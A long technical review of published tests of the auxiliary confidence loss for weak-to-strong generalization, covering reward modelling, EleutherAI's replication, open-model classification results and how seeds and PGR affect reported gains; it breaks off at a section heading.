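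Xu and colleagues also tested the confidence loss on two other kinds of data. On Amazon Polarity, where the model judges whether a product review is positive, the loss raised accuracy from 95.5% to 95.8%, from 95.9% to 96.5% and from 96.4% to 96.9% for the three Qwen pairs in the table. With 1,000 test reviews, these are gains of three to six reviews. On ImageNet, with AlexNet as the supervisor, the loss left a ResNet-50 student at 61.7% but raised a stronger ViT-B/8 student from 66.7% to 68.1%. Xu and colleagues don't report supervisor or ceiling accuracies, so none of their results convert directly to PGR. If those accuracies were the same as in Burns and colleagues' run with the same models, the ViT-B/8 student's gain of 1.4 points would be about 0.08 in PGR.

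As printed, their warm-up reverses the original. The formula weights the weak labels by beta and the student's own answers by one minus beta, and beta rises from 0 to its maximum. A student trained this way would start by learning only from its own hardened predictions. In the preference experiments, the student's output layer starts with random weights, so the first predictions would be little better than guesses, and the loss would reinforce them.

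This may be a mistake in the write-up, since the students ended up about as accurate as the naive ones. But reporting only the best setting could also have hidden any damage, because a short warm-up leaves most of the training to undo it. If the experiments used the printed version, the student's own answers would end up weighted at 0.5 or 0.25, rather than 0.5 or 0.75, and the results would be little evidence about the original loss.

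### A much weaker version of the loss

Yao and colleagues also tested the loss on CAI-Harmless, using GPT-2 models of four sizes with three seeds. They report that it slightly improved the student. They base this on comparing two plots and give no numbers, so readers can't check how small the improvement was.

Yao and colleagues set alpha to 0.2, well below the 0.5 or 0.75 of the original study, to limit the randomness and instability that the loss might introduce within a single batch. Their batches contained 16 items, half as many as in the original. The concern makes sense if the threshold depends on the batch. Even with the order of each pair shuffled, the median rule would harden about 1.6 of a perfect student's 16 predictions to the wrong answer on average, or 10%, compared with 7% for batches of 32. Yao and colleagues don't state how they set the threshold, and they write each item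 with the chosen response first, the order that causes problems for the median rule.

A low alpha reduces this noise, but it also removes most of the loss's intended effect. At 0.2, the supervisor's label has four times the weight of the student's own answer, whereas at 0.75 the student's answer has three times the weight of the label. In the worked example near the start, an alpha of 0.2 leaves nearly three quarters of the push towards the supervisor's answer, and the target favours the student's answer only if the supervisor is nearly undecided.

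Such cases are probably rare on CAI-Harmless. Students reach at least 93% accuracy there, which suggests that most weak labels are accurate and confident. HH-RLHF, where accuracy is below 70%, should have many more labels near 0.5, so even a small alpha would have more effect. Yao and colleagues didn't test the loss on that dataset.

The slight gain they report doesn't really conflict with the mostly negative results of Xu and colleagues, because the average change on CAI-Harmless for the three GPT-2 pairs in the table above was also a slight gain, of 0.11 points. The two papers share three authors and much of their set-up, so they aren't fully independent tests.

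### Six datasets and newer models

The broadest published test is in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which examines whether a reward model trained on weak labels from one dataset still works on another. The paper uses the confidence loss as a baseline for its own method. Three of its datasets concern helpfulness (HelpSteer3, Anthropic Helpful and UltraFeedback) and three concern harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4's evaluations instead of people's.

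A Llama model with 1 billion parameters supervised a Llama model with 8 billion, and a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion supervised a Qwen3 model with 8 billion. Each student trained on one dataset for three epochs and was then tested on that dataset's test set and those of the two others in the same category. The table shows how the confidence loss changed accuracy compared with naive finetuning, in percentage points averaged over three seeds. The gap is the ceiling's accuracy minus the supervisor's on the training dataset's test set.

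| Training data | Llama gap | Llama, same dataset | Llama, two other datasets | Qwen gap | Qwen, same dataset | Qwen, two other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 5.31 | −3.83 | +4.72 | 3.49 | +0.76 | +1.35 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 3.17 | −0.90 | −0.50 | 0.26 | +1.27 | +0.49 |
| UltraFeedback | 2.37 | −0.75 | −1.38 | 0.46 | +0.23 | −0.15 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 2.52 | +0.17 | +0.42 | 0.92 | −1.43 | −2.40 |
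| PKU-SafeRLHF | 3.36 | +0.17 | +0.09 | 0.08 | +0.41 | −1.03 |
| RAIL | 1.85 | −2.37 | −1.69 | 2.67 | −0.31 | +1.28 |

When students were tested on their own dataset's test set, the loss helped in 6 of 12 cases and lowered accuracy by 0.55 points on average. On the other datasets, it helped in 9 of 24 cases and raised accuracy by 0.10 points on average. Without the students trained on HelpSteer3, accuracy on the other datasets falls by 0.49 points on average.

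For the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, the confidence loss lowered the score on HelpSteer3 by 3.8 points but raised it by 6.6 on Anthropic Helpful and 2.8 on UltraFeedback. The averages don't show this trade-off. We might expect it if the student learned less from the weak labels and kept more of what it already knew, because it would then do worse on the dataset that the labels describe and better on others.

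Le and colleagues have some evidence for this. They froze the trained Llama students and fitted a linear classifier to their internal activations, using true HelpSteer3 labels. When the students had been trained with the loss, the classifier was 0.9 points less accurate on HelpSteer3 but 3.9 points more accurate on Anthropic Helpful. This trade-off isn't general, since with RAIL as the training data, the Llama student lost accuracy on all three harmlessness datasets.

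Reporting these results as PGR would be misleading. For Qwen on PKU-SafeRLHF, the supervisor scored 87.97% and the ceiling 88.05%, a gap of 0.08 points. The naive student scored 88.79%, a PGR of about 10, and the student trained with the loss scored 89.20%, a PGR of about 15. The increase in PGR from about 10 to about 15 comes from only five more correct answers on a test of 1,222 pairs.

The study has other weaknesses as a test of the confidence loss. Le and colleagues say they followed Burns and colleagues but don't report their alpha, threshold or warm-up, so readers can't tell whether they avoided the problem with the order of the responses. Chance variation is also hard to judge, because about four in ten of the standard deviations they print for the naive and confidence-loss students are exactly 0.72 or 0.77, which is strange for separate measurements on different tests.

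They also tried some of the Llama reward models on a task closer to actual use, picking the best of four responses to an UltraFeedback prompt. The loss raised the share of correct picks from 45.2% to 47.1% after training on HelpSteer3, left it at 44.2% after training on Anthropic Helpful, and lowered it from 53.6% to 52.8% after training on UltraFeedback. Again, the clearest gain came from the HelpSteer3 student on a dataset it hadn't trained on.

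### Are preferences harder to draw out of a base model?

Burns and colleagues did not establish why naive finetuning does so much worse on reward modelling than on language classification. Their results suggest that a base model has not already learned which response people would prefer. The extra language-model training used no preference labels but doubled or tripled PGR from about 10%, presumably by making the student more familiar with conversations between a person and an assistant.

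If so, the student would have little advantage over the supervisor for the confidence loss to preserve. Suppose the supervisor is 60% accurate, the ceiling is 75%, and the student peaks at a PGR of 15%, which is 62.25% accuracy. If the two models disagree on 200 of 1,000 pairs, the student is right on about 111 of them and the supervisor on about 89. Using the student's answer on all 200 would gain only about 22 correct answers. In the earlier example of a wide gap on a language task, the student was right on 300 of 350 disputed items.

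This explanation fits the ChatGPT data better than the later studies. Le and colleagues' Llama models were instruction-tuned, so they had already learned how an assistant should respond. Across both model families, the naive students finished on average only one point below the ceiling, and the loss still didn't help. Starting with a better sense of what people prefer evidently isn't enough to make the loss useful.

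### Noisy labels

People often disagree about which response is better, so even the true labels in a preference dataset contain a lot of noise. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a stronger model usually did better when trained on a weak model's labels than on human labels. On the helpfulness data, the best results came from keeping only the 30% of pairs on which the weak model was most confident. The paper didn't test the confidence loss, and it selected pairs by the supervisor's confidence, whereas the loss uses the student's. But its results suggest that many preference labels are unreliable, and that dropping the doubtful ones can help more than training on all of them.

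Noise in the test labels makes any real improvement look smaller. If a share e of the test labels is flipped at random, a model that is right with probability a gets a measured accuracy of

e + (1 − 2e) · a

If a quarter of the labels were flipped, the difference in measured accuracy between any two models would be half the true difference. A true gain of one point on HH-RLHF would show up as half a point. PGR wouldn't change, because the student's gain and the gap to the ceiling would both halve. Such noise can therefore help explain why the accuracy gains are so small, but not why PGR was only 10% on the ChatGPT data.

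A student can average out purely random errors in the training labels without the loss. But a supervisor trained on noisy labels should also be less certain, which gives the student's own answer more influence over the mixed target. This could be one reason the loss did better on HH-RLHF than on the cleaner CAI-Harmless data, although Xu and colleagues didn't measure it.

### Little room below the ceiling

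The 12 comparisons by Le and colleagues left no room for a large improvement. The supervisor was 2.2 points below the ceiling on average and never more than 5.3. The naive student closed about half of that gap, so a better method that reached the ceiling would gain only about one more point on average. CAI-Harmless has a similar problem, since a student that scores 96.5% can gain at most 3.5 points, even if the ceiling is 100%.

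Lack of room for improvement can't fully explain the confidence loss's poor result, because another method did better in the same runs. Le and colleagues penalized the student when its internal activations moved away from those of the original model. This raised average accuracy across the 12 comparisons by 1.1 points over naive finetuning, slightly past the ceiling, while the confidence loss lowered it by about half a point. Both methods are meant to preserve what the student already knows, but the penalty acts on the activations used to compute its answers, while the confidence loss acts on the answers themselves, including those from a barely trained output layer.

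### None of the published tests has a very wide gap

The original gain on language classification came with a student that had about ten million times its supervisor's compute. In the preference tests, the student is at most about 12 times as large as its supervisor, the ratio between GPT-2 XL and the smallest GPT-2. In the original study, the loss did slightly worse than naive finetuning at such sizes, even on language tasks. Consistent with this, the loss added only 0.3 to 0.6 points with the same Qwen models on Amazon Polarity, an ordinary language-classification task.

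The small effects may therefore have more to do with the models than with human preferences. The ChatGPT data would be a better test, because naive finetuning closed only about 10% of the gap there across a wide range of model sizes. A useful experiment would first give all the students the extra language-model training, so that they could better predict human preferences before the confidence loss began to reinforce their answers. It would then compare students finetuned with and without the loss.

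## Do the gains on language classification return with open models?

The gains return only in part with open models. In tests on open language models, the auxiliary confidence loss has raised scores by a few points on some classification datasets and lowered them on others. No test has come close to the original 55-point rise in median PGR, but none has used as wide a gap between student and supervisor.

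### EleutherAI's replication

EleutherAI ran the broadest replication, in 2024, with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. It used the 22 original datasets and two others, with SciQ in two versions (with and without the supporting passage), for a total of 25. On four of these, the supervisor, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999 in ROC AUC, so there was no gap to recover. Such scores are suspiciously high for a model with half a billion parameters, and perhaps the formatting revealed the answers. EleutherAI excluded these four, so the comparison covers 21 datasets.

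Burns and colleagues trained all of the student's weights, but EleutherAI used low-rank finetuning (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small correction matrices added to them. LoRA may make the supervisor's mistakes harder to learn, in which case the confidence loss would have less overfitting to prevent. EleutherAI trained for up to three epochs, with early stopping based on the weak labels. The code processed one item at a time, so it computed the threshold from the last 32 predictions instead of a batch. Alpha was 0.5, and the write-up mentions no warm-up. Without one, the student's untrained guesses would have had half the weight from the first step.

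EleutherAI used the confidence loss by default, and PGR was above zero on all 21 datasets. This result alone doesn't show how well naive finetuning works. EleutherAI trained separate students with plain cross-entropy, and the confidence loss did better than cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets.

### Frequent small wins, a few larger losses

EleutherAI ran two significance tests and found only weak evidence of a benefit, despite wins on 16 of 21 datasets. A third test, the sign test, is easy to calculate from the number of wins.

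| Test | What it takes into account | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Sign test | Which method did better on each dataset | 0.013 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | Which did better, and how the differences rank by size | 0.079 |
| Paired t-test | The differences themselves | 0.135 |

The sign test uses the probability of getting at least 16 heads in 21 tosses of a fair coin, which is 1.3% (27,896 of 2,097,152 possible sequences). On this test alone, the loss seems to help on most datasets of this kind.

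The other tests are less favourable because the margins were usually larger where cross-entropy beat the confidence loss than where the confidence loss won. The Wilcoxon test ranks the 21 differences from smallest to largest, ignoring their direction, and adds up the ranks separately for wins and losses. The ranks sum to 231, so each side would get about 115 if the confidence loss had no effect. A p-value of 0.079 corresponds to roughly 156 for the wins and 75 for the losses, which gives the 16 wins an average rank of just under 10 and the five losses an average rank of 15.

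The t-test compares the average difference with the spread of the differences across datasets. With 21 datasets, a p-value of 0.135 means the average gain was only about a quarter of the standard deviation of the differences. Someone using the loss on a new dataset could expect a small gain more often than not, with some risk of a larger drop. The average effect could also be zero.

The sign test is the most favourable of the three, so quoting it alone would be misleading. It also treats the datasets as independent, although two of them are versions of SciQ. If both were wins, counting them once would give 15 wins in 20, with a p-value of 0.021. EleutherAI doesn't state whether its own tests used PGR or ROC AUC. If they used PGR, some of the larger losses could come from datasets where the supervisor and ceiling had similar scores.

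### The entropy and confidence-window variants

EleutherAI also tried two other ways of using the student's confidence. The first replaces the hardened prediction with the student's own probability, which turns the added term into a penalty on entropy:

L = (1 − alpha) · CE(f, f_w) + alpha · H(f)

The two versions differ most when the student's probability of yes is near 0.5. If that probability is 0.45 and the threshold is 0.5, the hardened target pushes the student's raw score towards no with a gradient of 0.45, compared with only 0.05 for the entropy penalty, both before multiplying by alpha. At a probability of 0.2, the gradients are almost equal, at 0.20 and 0.22. The entropy penalty also has no adjustable threshold to keep it from pushing most answers to the same side.

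The confidence-window variant uses ordinary cross-entropy but skips every item on which the student is confident. If the window were 0.3 either side of 0.5, the student would train only on items it gave a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. The loss would neither push its confident answers directly toward the weak labels nor reinforce them. EleutherAI set the window's width to the median confidence of the weak labels.

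EleutherAI plotted the PGR of both variants without giving the values, and judged that neither was convincingly better than cross-entropy. It didn't find the confidence loss convincingly better either, but said this was the only change it tried that showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

Other attempts to rely more on the student's existing knowledge failed too. EleutherAI had a trained student relabel its own training data, trained a fresh copy on the new labels, and repeated the process, without consistent improvement. It also fitted simple classifiers to the student's internal activations and dropped the roughly 10% of labels that differed most from their predictions, which gave poor results. EleutherAI suggested that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already draw out nearly all of the student's knowledge of these tasks. If so, any confidence term would have little to add.

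### Does this contradict the original result?

EleutherAI found a small, uncertain benefit from the auxiliary confidence loss. It argues that this doesn't contradict the original results, because Burns and colleagues also found little effect in the part of their range that covers EleutherAI's two models.

If this argument is right, the original claim could still hold despite EleutherAI's result, but the argument adds no evidence for the claim. The result would look much the same whether or not the loss works well at the widest gap. EleutherAI itself warns that its negative results may not carry over to larger models.

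### Science questions with five supervisors

Cui and colleagues found more consistent gains on SciQ than on slot filling, where their results showed no clear effect. They turned SciQ's multiple-choice questions into balanced yes-or-no items, trained each supervisor on 5,000 of them, and had it label another 5,000 for the student, Qwen-7B. They ran every experiment with three seeds and tested on 1,000 items. The student's ceiling was 89.8%.

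| Supervisor | Supervisor accuracy | Naive finetuning | Confidence loss | PGR, naive | PGR, confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | 71.7% | 80.8% | 82.8% | 0.503 | 0.614 |
| OPT-1.3B | 69.9% | 80.7% | 84.1% | 0.541 | 0.714 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 68.5% | 77.5% | 79.3% | 0.421 | 0.507 |
| BLOOM-1B1 | 72.9% | 82.3% | 84.3% | 0.556 | 0.677 |
| TinyLlama | 73.1% | 83.2% | 83.8% | 0.603 | 0.643 |

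Accuracy rose with all five supervisors, by two points on average, and PGR rose by about 0.11. The five comparisons share a student and a test set, so they are weaker evidence than five separate studies. Still, this is one of the clearer positive results on open models.

This gain also comes with a student that has only about six to ten times as many parameters as its supervisors. The gap in accuracy is large, at 17 to 21 points. This fits the idea that the benefit of the loss depends on how much better the student could do on the task, rather than on compute alone.

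Combining supervisors helped further. With three supervisors and the Bayesian method, the loss raised accuracy from 81.9% to 85.0%. With five, it raised accuracy from 83.1% to 86.6%, and PGR from 0.627 to 0.828. These gains, 3.1 and 3.5 points, are larger than those with four of the five single supervisors and about the same as the gain with the fifth, OPT-1.3B.

Without the confidence loss, the Bayesian method had no advantage over simply averaging the losses from the five supervisors' labels, which gave 83.2%. The formula helps explain this. The student gives each answer a positive number as its evidence, and for a label of yes the main part of the loss is

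log(a_yes + a_no) − log(a_yes)

This is ordinary cross-entropy for a student whose probability of yes is a_yes / (a_yes + a_no). The method adds a penalty on evidence for answers that the labels contradict. The Bayesian method beat averaging only when both used the student's own prediction as an extra label, and the margin was 1.3 points.

### The confidence loss as a baseline in later papers

Later papers mostly use the confidence loss as a baseline for their own methods. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) compared it with naive finetuning on SciQ, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and CosmosQA (commonsense questions about a story). They used OpenAI's public code with its default settings, and kept Qwen-14B as the student while varying the supervisor. They report one accuracy per setting, with no repeated runs.

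*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* tested the loss on Amazon reviews and medical exam questions, with three runs per setting. The next table gives both papers' results in percentage points. In the rows marked "shifted", the supervisor labelled reviews by people, or questions from a country's exam, that were not in its training data. The accuracy gap is the ceiling's accuracy minus the supervisor's. The size ratio compares parameter counts, assuming that "GPT-2" means the smallest version.

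| Supervisor and student | Size ratio | Task | Accuracy gap | Naive accuracy | Change with the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Qwen-14B | about 110 | SciQ | 28.7 | 77.90 | +4.30 |
| GPT-2, Qwen-14B | about 110 | BoolQ | 25.0 | 65.89 | −3.67 |
| GPT-2, Qwen-14B | about 110 | CosmosQA | 22.6 | 71.99 | +1.38 |
| Qwen-1.8B, Qwen-14B | 8 | SciQ | 9.6 | 88.10 | +1.40 |
| Qwen-1.8B, Qwen-14B | 8 | BoolQ | 11.0 | 80.85 | +1.68 |
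| Qwen-1.8B, Qwen-14B | 8 | CosmosQA | 10.6 | 81.37 | −0.03 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | Amazon reviews | 1.6 | 70.23 | −0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen2.5-7B | 14 | Amazon reviews | 1.7 | 68.61 | −0.43 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | Amazon reviews, shifted | 4.0 | 68.60 | −0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen2.5-7B | 14 | Amazon reviews, shifted | 4.4 | 67.69 | −0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen2.5-14B | 28 | Amazon reviews, shifted | 9.3 | 70.97 | −0.15 |
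| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Meditron-7B | 14 | Medical exams, shifted | 1.9 | 26.00 | +0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Meditron-70B | 140 | Medical exams, shifted | 10.7 | 27.57 | −0.03 |

The loss raised accuracy in 5 of the 13 comparisons. The dataset seems to matter at least as much as the gap. Both SciQ results are positive, as are all five from Cui and colleagues, but all five on Amazon reviews are negative. Testing only SciQ would make the loss look more reliable than it is.

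Lang and colleagues provide a cleaner test of whether a weaker supervisor means a larger gain, because they use the same student throughout. Replacing the Qwen-1.8B supervisor with the weaker GPT-2 raised the gain on SciQ from 1.4 to 4.3 points and turned a null result on CosmosQA into a gain of 1.4, in line with the original study. But on BoolQ it turned a gain of 1.7 points into a loss of 3.7. The average gain across the three datasets was larger with the stronger supervisor (1.0 points, compared with 0.7).

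Class imbalance may explain the BoolQ result. About 62% of BoolQ's answers are yes, and Lang and colleagues describe balancing the classes only for multiple-choice datasets. If they left BoolQ unbalanced, a model that always answered yes would score about 62%. The GPT-2 supervisor scored only 64.9%. The student trained with the confidence loss scored 62.2%, and students trained with two related losses in the same experiment scored 61.0% and 62.8%. All three students may have learned to answer yes nearly every time, with the added loss terms making them more confident in that answer. Burns and colleagues avoided this problem by balancing their datasets.

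The drops on Amazon reviews are small but consistent. For the four pairs with reported standard deviations, each drop is larger than the standard deviation of either method. But the test differs from the original in two ways. Each student was a frozen model with a trainable linear classifier on top, so its internal features couldn't adapt to the weak labels. Amazon's ratings also run from one to five stars, and a single median threshold can't separate five classes.

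A faulty implementation is an unlikely explanation, because the loss helped in the same paper's main image test. With AlexNet supervising ViT-B/8 on ImageNet, the loss raised accuracy from 66.8% to 68.3% over ten runs.

The medical results provide little evidence about the loss, because the supervisor scored 25.7% on four-option questions, where guessing would score 25%. Its labels therefore contained almost no information about the right answers, and neither method could learn much from them.

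### Comparison with other methods

Across Lang and colleagues' six settings, the confidence loss raised accuracy by 0.8 points on average. The product confidence loss, which Burns and colleagues had found clearly weaker, did almost as well. Reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures the student's distance from the weak labels in the opposite direction from ordinary training, raised it by 1.1 points. This loss has no term for the student's own hardened answers, yet it did at least as well as the confidence loss, as reverse cross-entropy did on preference data.

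Both papers tested the adaptive loss from *Vision Superalignment*, which adjusts alpha for each item. It did worse than naive finetuning in 11 of the 13 comparisons, while the original loss did worse in 8.

Lang and colleagues had more success by using the student's answers selectively. They trained the student to predict whether it would answer a question correctly, using true labels from ARC, a separate set of science questions. When the predicted probability was above 0.8, they replaced the weak label with the student's own answer. For the other questions, they adjusted the weak labels using those of similar questions. This method beat naive finetuning in all six settings, by 3.1 points on average, and scored 68.6% on BoolQ with GPT-2 as the supervisor. It uses some true labels, whereas the confidence loss uses none, but the results suggest that the student's own answers are more useful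 when something other than the loss identifies which of them to keep.

Filtering the weak labels can also match the confidence loss. Lang and colleagues got 89.5% on SciQ with the confidence loss. Shi and colleagues used the same Qwen-1.8B and Qwen-14B models and got 89.4% with one round of filtering and 89.7% with two. But the naive student scored 88.1% in Lang and colleagues' paper and 88.6% in Shi and colleagues' paper, although both followed OpenAI's public settings. That half-point difference is more than a third of the 1.4-point gain that Lang and colleagues measured.

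### Has anyone repeated the widest gap?

Nobody appears to have tested open models at a compute ratio as large as the original ten million. The largest size ratio in the table is 140, between Qwen2.5-0.5B and Meditron-70B. If compute grows with the square of the parameter count, as EleutherAI assumed, the compute ratio for that pair is about 20,000, or one five-hundredth of the original. The same rule gives about 13,000 for GPT-2 and Qwen-14B, though this is probably an underestimate because newer models train on much more text per parameter.

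A compute ratio of ten million would require a student with about 3,200 times as many parameters as its supervisor. If the supervisor were the smallest GPT-2, the student would need roughly 400 billion parameters. Meta released an open model of that size, Llama 3.1 405B, in 2024, so the experiment is possible but expensive. A tiny supervisor would allow a smaller student, but its labels might be close to guesses, as in the medical test. The experiment would also lack the very large student that the original gain seems to depend on.

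A newer student may leave less room for the loss to help. *Trust Functions* didn't test the confidence loss, but it ran naive finetuning on five multiple-choice datasets, including SciQ, with models from 2025. When Qwen3-0.6B labelled the data for Qwen3-14B, the student averaged 86.0%, compared with 52.6% for the supervisor and 87.0% for the student trained on true labels. That is a PGR of 0.97, and closing the rest of the gap would add only one point.

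The OLMo2 models in the same study would make a better test of the confidence loss. With a 1-billion-parameter supervisor, the 13-billion-parameter student averaged 74.7% after naive finetuning, less than a point above its score before finetuning. It averaged 81.2% when trained on true labels and 80.9% when trained on weak labels filtered with a trust function. Naive finetuning therefore left room for improvement, and a run with the confidence loss would show whether reinforcing the student's own answers could close any of the gap.

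## How much of a reported gain could come from random seeds or tuning?

The original gain on language classification, 16.5 points of accuracy in the earlier example, is too large for chance to explain. But many later results on open models are changes of one or two points, which a different seed or a better-tuned baseline can also produce.

### How PGR magnifies small differences

The narrower the gap between supervisor and ceiling, the more a small change in accuracy moves PGR.

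| Gap between supervisor and ceiling | Change in PGR from one point of accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.05 |
| 10 points | 0.10 |
| 5 points | 0.20 |
| 2 points | 0.50 |

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* includes datasets with very small and very large gaps between weak and ceiling accuracy. On Amazon reviews, where the gap was 1.7 points, the confidence loss lowered a Qwen2.5-7B student's accuracy by only 0.43 points but reduced PGR from 0.53 to 0.27. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife camera photos, the loss raised accuracy by 1.15 points but added only about 0.02 to PGR, because the gap was 51 points.

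The supervisor's and ceiling's scores also vary between runs. If the errors in the student's, supervisor's and ceiling's scores are e_s, e_w and e_c, and all are small compared with the gap, then

error in PGR ≈ [e_s − (1 − PGR) · e_w − PGR · e_c] / gap

Suppose PGR is 0.5 and each score used to compute it has an independent standard deviation of one point. If the gap between the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling is 20 points, PGR has a standard deviation of about 0.06. With a 2-point gap, the same approximation gives 0.6, but the actual spread is larger because PGR divides by the measured gap, which can come out close to zero.

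*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) found that its own version of PGR, which compares a model's performance in two prompt contexts, was noisy and occasionally extreme, so the researchers averaged the scores before calculating the ratio. For example, suppose the supervisor scores 88% and the student 89% in all three runs, while the ceiling scores 88.5%, 90% and 91.5%. The three PGRs are 2.0, 0.5 and 0.29, which average 0.93, but averaging the scores first gives a PGR of 0.5.

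Two students with the same supervisor and ceiling can be compared by accuracy alone, which avoids the noisy divisor.

### How many seeds does a test need?

Suppose the confidence loss truly adds one point of accuracy, and repeated runs of either method have a standard deviation of one point. With n independent runs per method, the standard error of the difference in mean accuracy is the square root of 2/n points. The last column below gives the chance that a two-sided t-test finds a gain at the 5% level.

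| Runs per method | Standard error, in points | Chance that the loss appears to hurt | Chance of a significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 24% | no test possible |
| 3 | 0.82 | 11% | 16% |
| 5 | 0.63 | 6% | 29% |
| 10 | 0.45 | 1% | 56% |
| 17 | 0.34 | 0.2% | 81% |

Most of the repeated tests of the loss use three seeds, which gives them only about a one-in-six chance of detecting a real one-point gain. A null result from three seeds therefore doesn't rule out a gain of that size. To reach the usual target of an 80% chance, detecting a two-point gain takes about 6 runs per method, and detecting a half-point gain takes about 64.

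Researchers need fewer runs if they train both students on the same weak labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* found that more accurate supervisors tend to produce more accurate students, and that supervisors trained with different seeds varied much more in accuracy on data from a new source. If each method had its own supervisor, one method could score higher just because its supervisor was more accurate. If the shared labels account for half of the variance between runs, detecting a one-point gain takes ten pairs of students instead of 17 runs per method.

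More seeds can't make up for a small test set. If exactly one of the two students is right on 100 of 1,000 test items, the choice of items alone gives the difference in their accuracy a standard error of one percentage point. At the same rate, 10,000 items would reduce it to about 0.3 points.

### Does the sign change in repeated runs?

The auxiliary confidence loss helps with some datasets and supervisors and hurts with others. Nobody appears to have published a seed-by-seed comparison, so it is unknown whether the loss can also help with one seed and hurt with another on the same data. Yao and colleagues, for example, give averages and error bars over three runs.

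The most repeated comparison is the image test in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, which averages results over ten runs. AlexNet supervised ViT-B/8 on every dataset. On the first three datasets, the student's images came from different cameras, hospitals or time periods than the supervisor's training images.

| Dataset | Supervisor | Naive finetuning | Confidence loss | Change |
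|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (wildlife photos) | 43.83% | 46.82% | 47.97% | +1.15 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides) | 66.90% | 67.83% | 68.90% | +1.07 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 26.18% | 25.68% | 24.75% | −0.93 |
| ImageNet (everyday photos) | 54.90% | 66.83% | 68.26% | +1.43 |

If single runs vary by one point, all four changes are at least two standard errors from zero. In that case, the loss would have a real effect, helping on three of these datasets and hurting on FMoW, where even the naive student did worse than its supervisor.

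The sign of the effect also depended on the supervisors. Averaged over the first three datasets, the loss raised accuracy by 0.43 points with the AlexNet supervisors above and by 0.58 points with AlexNet supervisors that had each trained on a different part of the data. With a mix of AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet supervisors, it lowered accuracy by 1.62 points.

Lang and colleagues report single runs, so their smaller effects could easily be chance. If runs have a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 1.41 points, and four of their six changes are smaller than 1.7 points. The two larger changes, on SciQ and BoolQ with GPT-2 as the supervisor, are harder to attribute to chance, and they are in opposite directions.

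### OpenAI's released code

Burns and colleagues describe their public code as "not well tested". They say it roughly reproduces the paper's results when run with several seeds, but by default it runs each setting with only one.

The seed in this code affects the student's training, which items go into the experiment, and how those items are divided between supervisor and student, so changing it also changes the weak labels. A fair comparison has to use the same seed for both losses. Some differences may remain even then, because results vary slightly between runs on different hardware, according to a comment in the plotting code.

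The repository shows expected results for two datasets as plots. For each dataset, the plotting code adds a table with the median PGR for each loss over all pairs of models. Its full list has seven models, from GPT-2 to Qwen-14B, which gives up to 21 pairs of a smaller supervisor and a larger student. The confidence loss could help greatly with the pair that differs most in size and still barely change this median. The paper's headline figure is instead a median over 22 datasets for one pair of models.

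The code handles one source of noise well by averaging the supervisor's and ceiling's accuracies over seeds before calculating PGR. Some other defaults are less suitable for measuring small effects. The original script used 200 test items, so an accuracy of 80% had a standard error of 2.8 points. The newer script raises the default to 10,000. According to a comment in the code, the learning rates are "not particularly tuned".

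### How Burns and colleagues tuned the loss

Burns and colleagues first got positive results with linear probes, which are much faster to train, and later moved to full finetuning. They tuned the settings of their methods using only models smaller than GPT-4 and 8 of the 22 datasets.

The separation between development and evaluation data was less strict for the project as a whole. Burns and colleagues write that they checked student models against true labels many times while developing their methods, but held out GPT-4 and "about half" of the language tasks throughout. About half is fewer than the 14 of 22 datasets outside the tuning group, so a few of those 14 may have influenced other decisions.

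They also tried about ten other approaches, including stronger weight decay, dropout, weight averaging and training on rephrased questions. They didn't tune all of these optimally, so some might have done better with more tuning. Choosing the best of many methods also tends to exaggerate its advantage. If 12 methods had no effect and their scores had independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one point, the best would appear to gain about 1.6 points on average.

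That bias is far too small to explain the headline result. Burns and colleagues also held out GPT-4 when choosing the method, so they couldn't have chosen it for lucky scores on that model.

The slight harm to small students is less certain. The paper's training details mention no repeated seeds, and small students are usually close to their supervisors in accuracy. If the gap is five points and single runs have a standard deviation of one point, the difference in PGR between the two methods has a standard deviation of about 0.28 on each dataset. The median difference over 22 datasets would then have a standard error of about 0.08, so a drop of a few hundredths in PGR for one pair of models could be chance. A similar drop across many pairs would be more convincing.

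### How much came from balancing the classes?

Burns and colleagues don't name the few settings where the balanced threshold significantly improved results. If those settings include the smallest supervisor paired with GPT-4 on many datasets, some of the headline gain would come from using the fact that half the answers are yes.

Knowing that half the correct answers are yes can help a biased student. If a student answers yes on 65% of a balanced test, at least 15% of its answers must be wrong. Researchers could give the naive student the same information by ranking its test predictions from most to least likely yes and counting the top half as yes. Any remaining advantage of the confidence loss would have to come from better ranking rather than a better cutoff.

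EleutherAI measured ROC AUC, which depends only on ranking, so the cutoff doesn't affect its results. The small, uncertain gain it found is consistent with balancing being part of the original effect, but its models were also much smaller than GPT-4, which could explain the difference too.

Balancing may matter more on uneven data, where the other confidence penalties that Burns and colleagues tried gave negative results. When yes answers don't make up half the data, researchers have to estimate their share from the weak labels, so any bias in the supervisor carries over into the estimate.

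### Tuning can change the baseline more than the loss does

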